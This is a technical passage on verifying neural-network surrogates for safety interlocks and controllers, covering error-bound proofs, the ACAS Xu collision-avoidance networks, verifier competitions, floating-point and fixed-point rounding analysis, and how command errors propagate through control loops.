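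The property can bound the error in only one direction. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) computes the largest underestimate and the largest overestimate of a grid model as two separate maximisation problems. Only an underestimate can cause a missed trip, so with a threshold of 590.99 °C and the error budget used so far, it is enough to prove that N(z) ≥ 591 wherever g(z) ≥ 595. The verifier can skip all inputs where the component is cooler than 595 °C, and a large error there would not affect the proof. Engineers would still want a looser bound on overestimates, to limit needless trips.

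### Process models and control laws

Chemical engineers use neural networks as surrogates when they optimise a design, because an optimiser may evaluate a model thousands of times. *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates* (2022) applies optimisation-based verification to such a surrogate in a steady-state reactor design problem. It bounds the surrogate's error over feasible designs and uses the model's own constraints to tighten the bound. A bound over the full range of each input would also count errors at input combinations that no feasible design has.

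*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) accounts for the worst-case error during training through active learning, in which the algorithm chooses its own new samples. A global optimiser, a program meant to find a function's maximum over its whole domain, searches for the largest error. The error bound is guaranteed only if the optimiser finds the true maximum. The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs, so the authors expect the method to suit mainly small problems.

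For networks that imitate a model predictive controller, the reference is the solution of an optimisation problem. This solution is straightforward to encode when the plant and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic. At the optimum, each limit either holds with equality or has no influence on the solution, and a solver can represent these two cases with a binary variable, as it does for a ReLU. The engineer can therefore put the network and the controller into one mixed-integer problem and solve for the state at which their commands differ most, without running the controller at sample points.

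*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes the worst-case error between a network and a controller of this kind. If this error is below the disturbance that the controller can tolerate, the network also keeps the system stable (see the section on control loops). This proof covers every state, unlike the random tests that Hertneck and colleagues ran on a chemical reactor. But the reactor was nonlinear, and the encoding for linear plants doesn't apply to it directly.

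### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Once a second, it uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Look-up tables hold a score for each advisory in each situation, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The tables are large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to replace them. Pagetti (2023), in a presentation on certifying such systems, reports that the networks cut the storage needed from 4 GB to 3 MB.

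These networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers, and researchers check ten properties of them. Course slides from École Polytechnique describe one of these properties: the network should advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

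A network could satisfy all ten properties and still disagree with the tables in many situations. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) objected that the properties have no explicit link to the standard that governs the system. They treated the tables as the requirement. They trained new networks on every table entry and deliberately let them overfit, which does little harm when the training data include the whole table.

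They compared the network's advice with the table's instead of bounding the error in the costs. Only the advice matters, and a small network can't closely follow one of the costs, which jumps quickly from 0 to 15,000 at distances below 5,000 feet. They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also one the table gives there. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network has to give that one.

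The check ran in two stages. DeepPoly went through all the boxes in about 15 minutes for each set of networks. It settled the boxes where one advisory clearly had the lowest cost, but not those where the costs were close. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the remaining boxes for 48 to 63 hours. For the new networks, the boxes that failed take up about 4 kB of memory, or roughly 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. For an earlier published set of networks, they take up 974 kB, or about 40,000 boxes.

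In flight, a simple program checks which box the aircraft is in. If the box is on the list of failures, the system uses the original table entries instead of the network. This hybrid keeps most of the memory saving, and the network can be wrong in some boxes as long as engineers know which ones.

Damour and colleagues limited their proof to horizontal manoeuvres with both aircraft at fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes to check. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time. The full input space has about 37 billion boxes, and checking them at the same rate would take more than 600 years of computing. The boxes are independent, so many machines could share the work, but exact proof at this scale would be a major project even for a network with five inputs. The 2026 design discussed in the first section avoids the problem by accepting only discrete inputs. Neither approach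 shows that aircraft following the advice will stay apart, because that depends on the whole control loop.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives an idea of the problems that researchers now set for verifiers. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. These five benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues show the range:

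| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Property | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | advice in given situations | 2 minutes |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | output close to a linear model | 15 minutes |
| Electricity grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | violations of physical limits are small | 10 minutes |
| Two-level lattice | 2 | 17,000–67 million | output above or below a given value | 10 minutes |
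| VGGNet16 | 150,000 | 138 million | image keeps its label | 20 minutes |

An error bound for an interlock has to cover the whole operating domain, so the benchmarks with two to five inputs are a better guide than the image benchmarks. Judging by parameter counts alone, verifiers seem able to cope with almost any network an interlock might use, but the image problems cover only tiny changes around a single picture, and some VGGNet16 problems change just one pixel. The electricity benchmark is in between, because it has many inputs but each problem covers only a limited range around one pattern of demand.

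A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It includes some problems whose answers the organisers already know, and others with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. Some tools report a property as verified on weaker grounds than a proof. SobolBox does so when its search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. NNV can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probability. A team at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool. This doesn't make its proofs wrong, but an engineer who relies on any verifier needs separate evidence that the verifier is correct.

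### Why smaller errors cost more to prove

The amount of computation a proof needs depends on the slack, the difference between the tolerance ε and the network's true worst-case error. In the x² example, the true error is 0.0625. Proving a bound of 0.07 with intervals took 200 equal pieces, while proving 0.063 takes 3,000 and proving 0.0626 takes 15,000. Choosing the pieces more cleverly would reduce these numbers, but they would still grow as the slack shrinks.

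With intervals, the slack shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces, but with linear bounds or Zakrzewski's gradients it shrinks with the square of the width. Reducing the slack a hundredfold therefore takes about 100 times as many pieces per axis with intervals and about 10 times as many with linear bounds. With six inputs, the total number of pieces grows by a factor of about 10¹² with intervals and 10⁶ with linear bounds.

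Extra accuracy can therefore reduce the computation needed for a proof if the tolerance stays the same. Suppose the engineers in the trip example need to prove an error bound of 4 °C. If the network's true worst-case error is 3.9 °C, the slack is 0.1 °C. If the error is 0.05 °C, the slack is 3.95 °C, about 40 times larger. With two inputs, linear bounds would need about a fortieth as many pieces. This reduction seems a better reason to train a network beyond the required accuracy than the small gain in the trip threshold.

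Proving that a network is accurate to near machine precision is harder, because the tolerance shrinks along with the error. Suppose a smooth network with one input, ranging from −1 to 1, matches its reference function exactly in value and slope at every grid point, and the slope of the error changes by at most 10 per unit of input. By Taylor's theorem, an error bound of 10⁻¹³ requires grid points less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ apart, or about seven million points. At a million evaluations a second, this takes seven seconds. With two inputs, the same bound requires 10¹⁴ points and takes about three years. Six inputs would require about 3 × 10⁴³ points.

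A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which needs at least 1.1 million pieces to approximate x² on [0, 1] to within 10⁻¹³. A deep network can produce that many pieces with few units, since each layer can double the number, but an exact verifier may have to examine the pieces one by one.

### How library functions are proved accurate

Computers already rely on approximations that people have proved accurate to about sixteen digits. When a program calls the exponential function, the mathematical library doesn't compute eˣ exactly but evaluates a short formula that is very close to it. The proof of its accuracy is manageable because the designers chose the formula to make it so:

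1. Write x = k ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between −0.347 and 0.347. Then eˣ = 2ᵏeʳ. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent of a floating-point number, so the approximation has to work only on this small range of r.
2. Replace eʳ with a polynomial, such as 1 + r + r²/2 + … + r¹³/13!. Taylor's theorem bounds the error by √2 × 0.347¹⁴/14!, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.
3. Bound the rounding error of each of the few dozen operations that compute r and the polynomial, and add up their effects.

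The second step covers every r in the range without testing any values. Libraries usually use a polynomial with fewer terms, fitted to minimize the worst-case error. To prove its accuracy, a program subtracts it from a longer Taylor polynomial whose error is known, then bounds the difference. Because both are polynomials, most of each coefficient cancels exactly before the program computes any bounds. A verifier for networks can't do this, because a sum of tanh or sine units has no coefficients to subtract from those of the reference function. The verifier has to enclose two large quantities very tightly to show that they nearly cancel.

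Library functions also take few arguments. A single-precision function of one variable has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that checks a million per second can check them all in 72 minutes. For two variables, the same check would take more than 500,000 years.

If the reference function is a known smooth formula with one or two inputs, engineers can use these methods for a controller by dividing the domain into small cells, fitting a polynomial on each, and proving its error with Taylor's theorem. Nobody can currently prove the same accuracy for a typical network with comparable effort. Networks are more attractive when there are many inputs or the reference is a slow simulator. In those cases a proof to sixteen digits is infeasible, but a proof to within a few degrees may still be possible.

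## Rounding error in the deployed network

The proofs in the previous section bound the difference between the reference function and N, the network in exact arithmetic. The interlock in the trip example receives R(z), the output of the network as the hardware runs it. The error budget allowed 0.01 °C for the difference between N and R. Whether that is enough depends on the number format, the size of the weights and the number of layers.

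### Rounding and the order of addition

If the exact result of a floating-point operation is s, the computed result is s(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. The unit roundoff is half the machine precision. It is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory and energy.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In single precision, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1, the correct answer. Near 10⁸, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so 1 + 10⁸ rounds back to 10⁸. The large numbers then cancel, so a rounding error of about 10⁻⁸ of the number being rounded becomes an error of 100% of the correct answer.

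### The error of one weighted sum

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A bound on the rounding error of one such sum takes four steps:

1. Rounding each product turns wᵢxᵢ into wᵢxᵢ(1 + δ).
2. Each addition multiplies everything added up so far by another factor of (1 + δ). No product goes through more than n − 1 additions, so it collects at most n such factors, including the one from step 1.
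3. The computed sum is therefore the sum of wᵢxᵢ(1 + θᵢ), where |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. This is at most nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu is less than 1.
4. Subtracting the exact sum and taking absolute values gives

|error| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · |w|ᵀ|x|

Here |w|ᵀ|x| is the sum of the absolute values of the products. With 64 terms in single precision, the bound is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ · |w|ᵀ|x|. It holds for any order of addition, because step 2 doesn't depend on the order.

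If all 64 products are positive, the relative error is at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the products have magnitudes of about 1 and nearly cancel to leave 0.01, the error can be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2.4% of the result. The bound is also pessimistic. For (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸, it is about 36, while the actual error is 1.

### How the error grows through the layers

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends this bound to a whole network. Each layer passes on the error it receives and adds some of its own. Leaving out the biases and some terms that are negligible in single precision, the error D after a layer is at most

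D_new = s·D_old + (n + 1)u·a·r

where s is the most the layer can stretch a distance, a is the same factor when every weight is replaced by its absolute value, and r is the greatest possible length of the vector entering the layer. The calculation needs only the weights and a limit on the size of the inputs, so it covers the whole operating domain at once.

Suppose the trip network has five layers with 64 inputs each, a is 6 in every layer, and the input vector has a length of at most 1. On the scale of 500 °C per unit, the bounds are:

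| Largest stretch per layer | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 °C | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C |
| 2 | 0.9 °C | 2 × 10⁻⁹ °C |
| 4 | 15 °C | 3 × 10⁻⁸ °C |

All three networks are far inside the 0.01 °C allowance in double precision, but all exceed it in single precision. For the network with a stretch of 2, single precision raises the total error bound from 9.01 to 9.93 °C, so the trip threshold has to drop from 590.99 to 590.07 °C. In half precision, the bound for the same network is over 7,000 °C and therefore useless.

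The actual rounding error is usually much smaller than these bounds, because the layers rarely all amplify the error by the maximum amount and many of the individual errors cancel. But an engineer who writes 0.01 °C in the error budget needs to justify that number with more than the fact that single precision has seven digits.

The bounds also assume that no value overflows, meaning that none exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Murray checks this layer by layer, together with the rounding error. Half precision overflows most easily of the three formats because its largest number is only 65,504.

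### Rounding as a small change to the weights

Numerical analysts often ask how much they would have to change a problem for the computed answer to be exactly right. This amount is the backward error. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, apply the idea to networks. They prove that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. In a layer with n inputs, no weight differs by a relative amount of more than about

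(n + ℓ/κ)u

where ℓ is the rounding error of the activation function in multiples of u, and κ is its condition number, the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1%. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2 on their system. When the input to tanh is small, κ is close to 1, so a layer with 64 inputs in single precision behaves like an exact layer whose weights are off by at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ of their size.

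This suggests a way to extend a proof to the running program. If a verifier treats each weight as an interval of that width and proves the error bound for every network within those intervals, the proof also covers the rounded network, whatever the order of addition. The intervals would make the proof harder, and the verifier would need a lower limit on κ.

Multiplying the backward error by the condition number of the whole network gives a rule-of-thumb estimate of the output error when errors are small. With a condition number of 1,000, a backward error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ can become an output error of 0.4%, or about 2 °C at 600 °C.

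The formula also shows a weakness of S-shaped units. At an input of 5, tanh is nearly flat and κ is about 0.0009, so the bound on the change in the weights grows from 66u to about 2,270u. This isn't necessarily harmful, because a large change in the weights has little effect on the output of a flat function. However, Beuzeville and colleagues warn that low precision can push such units all the way to 1 or −1, and a unit stuck at 1 gives the same output at 590 °C as at 610 °C. They recommend higher precision for these units.

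For very wide layers, a bound proportional to n is far too pessimistic. If each rounding error averages zero regardless of the earlier errors, n can be replaced by λ√n, and the bound for each sum fails with a probability of at most 2exp(−λ²/2). For 10,000 terms and λ = 5, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 500. Stochastic rounding, in which the hardware rounds up or down at random, guarantees this assumption. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so its error at a given operating point, like the approximation error, is the same every time. The bound proportional to n doesn't rely on the assumption, so it is safer for an interlock.

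### Proofs that failed for the running program

A verifier that is sound for the exact network N can still be wrong about R. Jia and Rinard showed this for image classifiers in *Exploiting verified neural networks via floating point numerical error* (2021). A verifier had reported that no image within a certain distance of a given image would get a different label. As Murray recounts, Jia and Rinard looked for images almost exactly that far from the point where the label changes. For those images, rounding was enough to make the verifier's claim false.

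The verifiers they studied give exact answers, with no safety margin. Murray asked whether a more conservative method would be safe. He tested a certifier that multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant by the size of the input change, which usually overestimates the effect. The certifier had itself been formally verified, and it calculated in exact fractions. He still found 30 counterexamples for each of three image networks. Each is a pair of inputs that the running network labels differently, although the certifier had ruled this out. The distance between the inputs depended on the precision:

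| Format | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| Half precision | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These distances are tiny compared with the 0.14 to 0.3 that people normally certify for these networks. At these larger distances, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image. So the exact-arithmetic certificates seem to hold in practice for ordinarily trained networks in single precision, though the certifier cannot verify this.

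Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray altered the same networks so that their rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for test images were then false at the normal distances.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested ten verifier set-ups on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. Every set-up, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, missed some of the bad behaviour. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single. Another scored 98.11% on a graphics processor when given ten images at a time and 0.11% on the same processor when given one, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

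The opening example shows how a careful verifier can miss this. Suppose the verifier computes 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) in interval arithmetic, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. But a program that computes (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that an interval calculation is safe for the running program if it follows the same order of operations, but that there is no such guarantee if the order is unknown. They also suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

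Engineers who train their own network and keep control of its weights have little reason to fear sabotage. The experiments matter more to a plant that buys a trained network from a supplier, because neither good test results nor a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would reveal the sabotage.

### Including rounding in the proof

Rounding error can affect the verifier's own calculations as well as the network. The usual remedies are intervals that round outwards or exact fractions, but exact fractions are slow. The certifier Murray tested needed tens of hours to compute the stretch factor of one large layer. He got practically the same number in under 20 seconds by using double precision and adding a proven allowance for its rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and several other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

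To account for rounding in the network, Murray's certifier adds the layer-by-layer error bound to the condition the network must satisfy. In double precision, this did not lower the share of inputs certified for any of his networks. In half precision, the certifier could certify nothing. In single precision, the effect varied between networks. The share of test images certified fell from 95.7% to 95.5% for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and from 46.1% to 18.9% for one that classifies small colour photographs.

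Measurements can recover part of this loss. Running the network on the same input in single and double precision gives two outputs. Their difference, plus the tiny double-precision error bound, is a guaranteed limit on the single-precision error at that input. If the trip network's two outputs differ by 0.0002 °C, for example, the rounding error is at most 0.0002 °C plus about 10⁻⁹ °C. This limit holds only for the measured input. For the inputs around it, Murray uses the double-precision run to measure how large the values in each layer are, which gives a smaller r in the formula above. With these measurements, the share of certified photographs rose to 33.0%.

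GPUPoly, a version of the DeepPoly verifier for graphics processors, can also account for rounding, but it adds an allowance to every product. In single precision, these allowances accumulate so quickly that GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray's certifier handles only ReLU networks, since computing tanh introduces rounding that his theory doesn't cover. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

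### Checking the code itself

A software verifier analyses the program that will run, including its number formats and the order of its operations, so in principle it closes the gap completely. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs ranging from a single activation function to a network with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, already known to be true in 450 cases and false in 462.

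One of the simplest programs computes SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.000003. This drop of 6 × 10⁻⁸ won't affect an interlock, but it invalidates a proof that relies on the function never decreasing.

Manino and colleagues gave eight verifiers up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no answer on the rest. These are some of the categories:

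| What the program contains | Cases | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| one activation function | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| one function from the maths library | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| a network that approximates a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| a controller trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. (Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes.) An engineer who wants a proof needs the tool to confirm true properties, and ESBMC confirmed only 76 of the 450. PeSCo made the most dangerous mistakes, reporting ten false properties as true.

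Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 cases but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The polynomial networks are the closest to the trip example, because the property is a bound on the network's error over a short interval. Although each network has only one input, ESBMC solved just 6 of the 96 cases. Manino and colleagues found the right answers by running each network on every single-precision number in its range. This exhaustive test is easier than a proof and also covers rounding, but it is feasible only because there is one input.

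### Controllers in fixed-point arithmetic

Many small processors have no floating-point hardware, so they store numbers in fixed point, as integers with an implied binary point at a set position. With π bits after the point, neighbouring numbers are always 2^(−π) apart, so the bound on rounding error is the same for large and small numbers. If nothing overflows, addition is exact and the order of addition doesn't matter. Szász and colleagues mention fixed point as a promising way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

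Usually, engineers convert a trained network to fixed point and check on test data that it still works. Lohar (2023), in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis*, describes a tool called Aster that starts from an error limit and chooses the number of bits so that the limit provably holds for every permitted input. She developed it with Jeangoudoux, Volkova and Darulova. Aster works in three steps:

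1. It calculates the range of every value in the network and reserves enough bits before the point to prevent overflow.
2. It decides how many bits each operation needs after the point. This is a mixed-integer programming problem, in which the total error must stay below the limit and the cost of the hardware should be as low as possible. The exact error formulas are too complicated for the solver, so Aster replaces them with simpler ones that never underestimate the error.
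3. It gives each weighted sum enough internal precision to be correctly rounded at the end.

One of Lohar's examples is a network that steers a simple model of a car, with four inputs and 500 hidden units. Its first input ranges from −0.6 to 9.55, so the integer part takes five bits, including the sign. A 32-bit number then has 27 bits left for the fraction, so storing that input causes an error of at most 2⁻²⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

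The third step can save a lot of bits. In the trip example, 0.01 °C is 2 × 10⁻⁵ of a unit. If the last layer adds 64 products and cuts each one off π bits after the binary point, the error can reach 64 × 2^(−π), so the layer needs 22 bits after the point to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁵. If it keeps the products in full and cuts off only the final sum, 16 bits are enough.

Truncating a two's complement number always rounds it down, so truncation errors in the last layer all make the estimate too low instead of averaging out. This can cause the interlock to miss a trip. Rounding to the nearest value would avoid this bias, but it takes more circuitry or time.

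Lohar compared Aster with Daisy, a general tool for choosing number formats, on a set of neural controllers from the research literature. Aster found a workable design for considerably more of them, and its designs needed fewer clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. Aster itself also ran much faster than Daisy on networks with thousands of parameters. Aster must be given an error limit, which normally comes from an analysis of how much error the control loop can tolerate (see the next section). This limit covers only the difference between the fixed-point network and the exact one, so in the trip example it would replace the 0.01 °C for rounding and leave the other three bounds unchanged.

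### Why the computing environment must stay fixed

An update that leaves every weight unchanged can still change a network's output. A new compiler may reorder additions if its settings allow it, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. Szász and colleagues list the processor, the amount of memory, the linear algebra library, the machine learning framework and the batch size as other possible causes. ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, doesn't specify the order of operations, so two programs that load the same file can give different results.

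Mathematical functions are another source of differences, because the C language leaves the accuracy of functions such as tanh to whoever writes the library. Some frameworks also replace extremely small numbers with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in single precision, so he ran his networks with simpler code that followed the standard rules.

How tightly an engineer has to control the compiler and processor depends on the kind of evidence. The bound nu/(1 − nu) · |w|ᵀ|x| holds for every order of addition, so it still applies after most changes to either. It no longer applies if the new hardware uses a shorter number format, or a faster algorithm that doesn't compute the same products. A proof that follows one order of operations gives a tighter bound, but any change to that order invalidates the proof. An exhaustive test likewise doesn't cover a program compiled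 differently.

The simplest policy is to freeze the compiled program, its libraries and the processor type together, and to run the network on one input at a time in a fixed order. Engineers can also store the outputs for a few thousand inputs and check after every update that the network still reproduces them bit for bit. Any difference means that the arithmetic has changed and the analysis needs to be reviewed. A complete match is good evidence that the arithmetic is unchanged, but not proof, since other inputs may take a different path through the code.

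### When rounding matters

For most networks in single or double precision, rounding is a minor source of error. Manino and colleagues converted networks from the verification competition into single-precision C code and checked 208 properties known to be false for the exact networks. They reproduced the violation for 206 of them. In the trip example with a stretch of 2, even the pessimistic single-precision bound on rounding error, 0.9 °C, is less than a quarter of the 4 °C approximation error, and in double precision the rounding error is negligible.

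In half precision and the 8-bit formats, rounding can easily be the largest error in the budget. In any format, rounding also matters when large values inside the network nearly cancel, or when a proof leaves very little slack. The previous section described a proof that N(z) is at least 591 °C whenever the model gives 595 °C or more. With a threshold of 590.99 °C, that leaves 0.01 °C for rounding. If the network runs in single precision with a rounding error bound of 0.93 °C, the engineers have to prove that N(z) is at least 591.92 °C or lower the threshold.

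Rounding matters most for networks trained to near machine precision. If engineers train a network in double precision to an error of 10⁻¹⁶ and then store its weights in single precision, each weight changes by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size, and this change alone removes most of the extra accuracy. Even if the network stays in double precision, the rounding bound for the five-layer network with a stretch of 2 is 3.5 × 10⁻¹² of a unit, about 35,000 times the approximation error. The real error may well be close to 10⁻¹⁶, but the engineers would have to run the network in a format with more digits than double precision to prove it.

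## From an accurate function to a safe control loop

The error bounds so far apply to a single output. A network controlling a plant runs at every control step, and each wrong command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Depending on the plant, small errors can shrink or grow over time.

### How a command error builds up

Suppose a second network in the trip example's plant sets the heating power once a second, imitating a reference controller. If it gave exactly the reference controller's commands, the temperature would follow an ideal path. Let d be the distance from that path in degrees. Three numbers limit how d can grow:

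- ρ is the factor by which the ideal loop multiplies a deviation in one step. If ρ is 0.95, a deviation of 1 °C shrinks to 0.95 °C.
- ε is the network's worst-case command error, here 0.5 kW.
- b is the gain, the temperature change that one kilowatt of error causes in one step, here 0.1 °C.

In each step, the loop shrinks the old deviation and the network adds a new one, so

d(t+1) ≤ ρ·d(t) + bε

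If the plant starts on the ideal path, the deviation after k steps is at most bε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(k−1)). When ρ is below 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), and therefore

d ≤ bε/(1 − ρ)

With the same network, the deviation stays within 1 °C when ρ = 0.95 and within 5 °C when ρ = 0.99. The deviation can reach these limits because the error can push the temperature in the same direction at every step while the plant stays at one operating point.

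The loop therefore determines the required precision. To keep the deviation within D, engineers need ε ≤ D(1 − ρ)/b. For D = 1 °C, that allows an error of up to 0.5 kW if ρ is 0.95 but only 0.1 kW if ρ is 0.99. Much greater precision has little benefit, because at ρ = 0.99 an error of 10⁻⁴ kW causes a deviation of at most 0.001 °C, and other disturbances, such as changes in the cooling water, will usually be far larger.

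For ρ ≥ 1, the formula gives no bound. At ρ = 1, nothing corrects the deviation, and an error of 0.5 kW can add 0.05 °C every second, or 180 °C in an hour. At ρ = 1.05, the same error can cause a deviation of 1 °C within 15 seconds. If the network were accurate to 10⁻¹⁶ kW, reaching 1 °C would take about 12 minutes, so even machine precision would only delay the deviation.

A network that estimates the plant's state for a conventional controller affects the loop in a similar way. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is 20, an error of 0.1 in the estimate changes the command by up to 2.

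### Choosing the tolerated error first

Hertneck and colleagues' chemical reactor could tolerate a command error of 0.0051 because they had designed its predictive controller to withstand one. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, set out a similar design procedure. The engineers first choose ε. They then calculate how far the plant could stray from the controller's plan if every command were off by up to ε, and make the controller plan to stay that much further inside the plant's limits. After n steps, the plant can stray by at most

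(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) · bε

where L is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its state. This is the same sum as before with L in place of ρ. The plan fixes its commands in advance, so L describes the plant without feedback and is often above 1.

One of their examples is a drone that moves up and down, with L = 1.05 and b = 0.05. They allowed a thrust error of 3 newtons in a range from −30 to 30. Together with a small outside disturbance, this lets the drone stray by up to 9.4 (in metres and metres per second) after 29 steps, or about 1.5 seconds. The controller therefore has to give up 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range by the end of its plan. Alsmeier and colleagues note that including corrective feedback in the plan might limit this growth, but engineers would have to prove that it does.

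Their main example is a simulated reactor with four measured concentrations. The network sets the feed concentration between 1.0 and 1.5, with a tolerated error of 0.05. To guarantee this, they used the nearest-sample bound from the section on errors between training samples. The controller's estimated slope was 3.15, and training kept the network's slope below 3.5. After allowing 0.01 for the error at the samples, they needed a fill distance of at most 0.006, which took 6.4 million samples.

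In 100 simulated runs, the largest error was 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, 58 times smaller than the tolerance. An error of that size moves the reactor's state by at most 0.00004 per step, while the simulated outside disturbance could move it by 0.001. A more precise network would make no noticeable difference to this reactor.

The guarantee has two gaps. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the controller's slope at 10,000 points, and it may be steeper between them. The proof also requires the nearest sample to lie in the same smooth region of the control law, because the command can change abruptly from one region to the next. They acknowledge that a dense grid alone doesn't ensure this.

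### Reachable sets, invariants and Lyapunov functions

Engineers can also analyse the network and the plant together, without a reference controller. The proof then does not need to bound the approximation error, because the network may differ from any reference as long as the loop stays safe. It must still account for sensor and rounding errors.

Reachability analysis follows every possible state of the plant forward in time:

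1. Start with the set of all states in which the plant may begin.
2. Enclose all the commands the network can give for those states, using bounds like those in the section on proofs.
3. Widen this enclosure by ε, to cover rounding and any other command error that the analysis leaves out.
4. From the plant's equations, enclose all the states the plant can be in at the next step.
5. If this enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the proof fails. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

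The proof covers only as many steps as the program computes. Each enclosure is also slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next one, so after many steps the enclosures can become too large to prove anything.

An invariant is a set of states that the loop can't leave. To prove that a set is invariant, engineers show that from every state in the set, and for every error up to ε, the next state is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the proof covers unlimited time. In the heating example with ρ = 0.95, deviations of up to 1 °C form an invariant, because 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 = 1. Deviations of up to 0.8 °C don't, because the next one could be 0.81 °C. Reducing ε to 0.4 kW would make this smaller set invariant, because 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.8.

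A Lyapunov function gives each state a number V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V always falls, the plant approaches its target. With a command error, the condition becomes V(next) ≤ ρV + cε for some constant c. V is then certain to fall only while it is above cε/(1 − ρ), so the plant settles into a region around the target whose size depends on ε. Using V instead of ordinary distance can make the formula apply to a loop that seems to have ρ above 1. In a stable loop, the distance from the target may grow for a few steps before it shrinks, while a well-chosen V falls at every step.

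Fink and colleagues compare these methods in their review for CERN. Reachability analysis usually covers only a limited number of steps. Lyapunov functions, and the related barrier functions that mark the edge of a safe set, can cover unlimited time, but finding valid ones for large nonlinear networks is still a research problem.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier concern one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. Once a second, the system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. That network issues the next advisory, and the aircraft flies straight or turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

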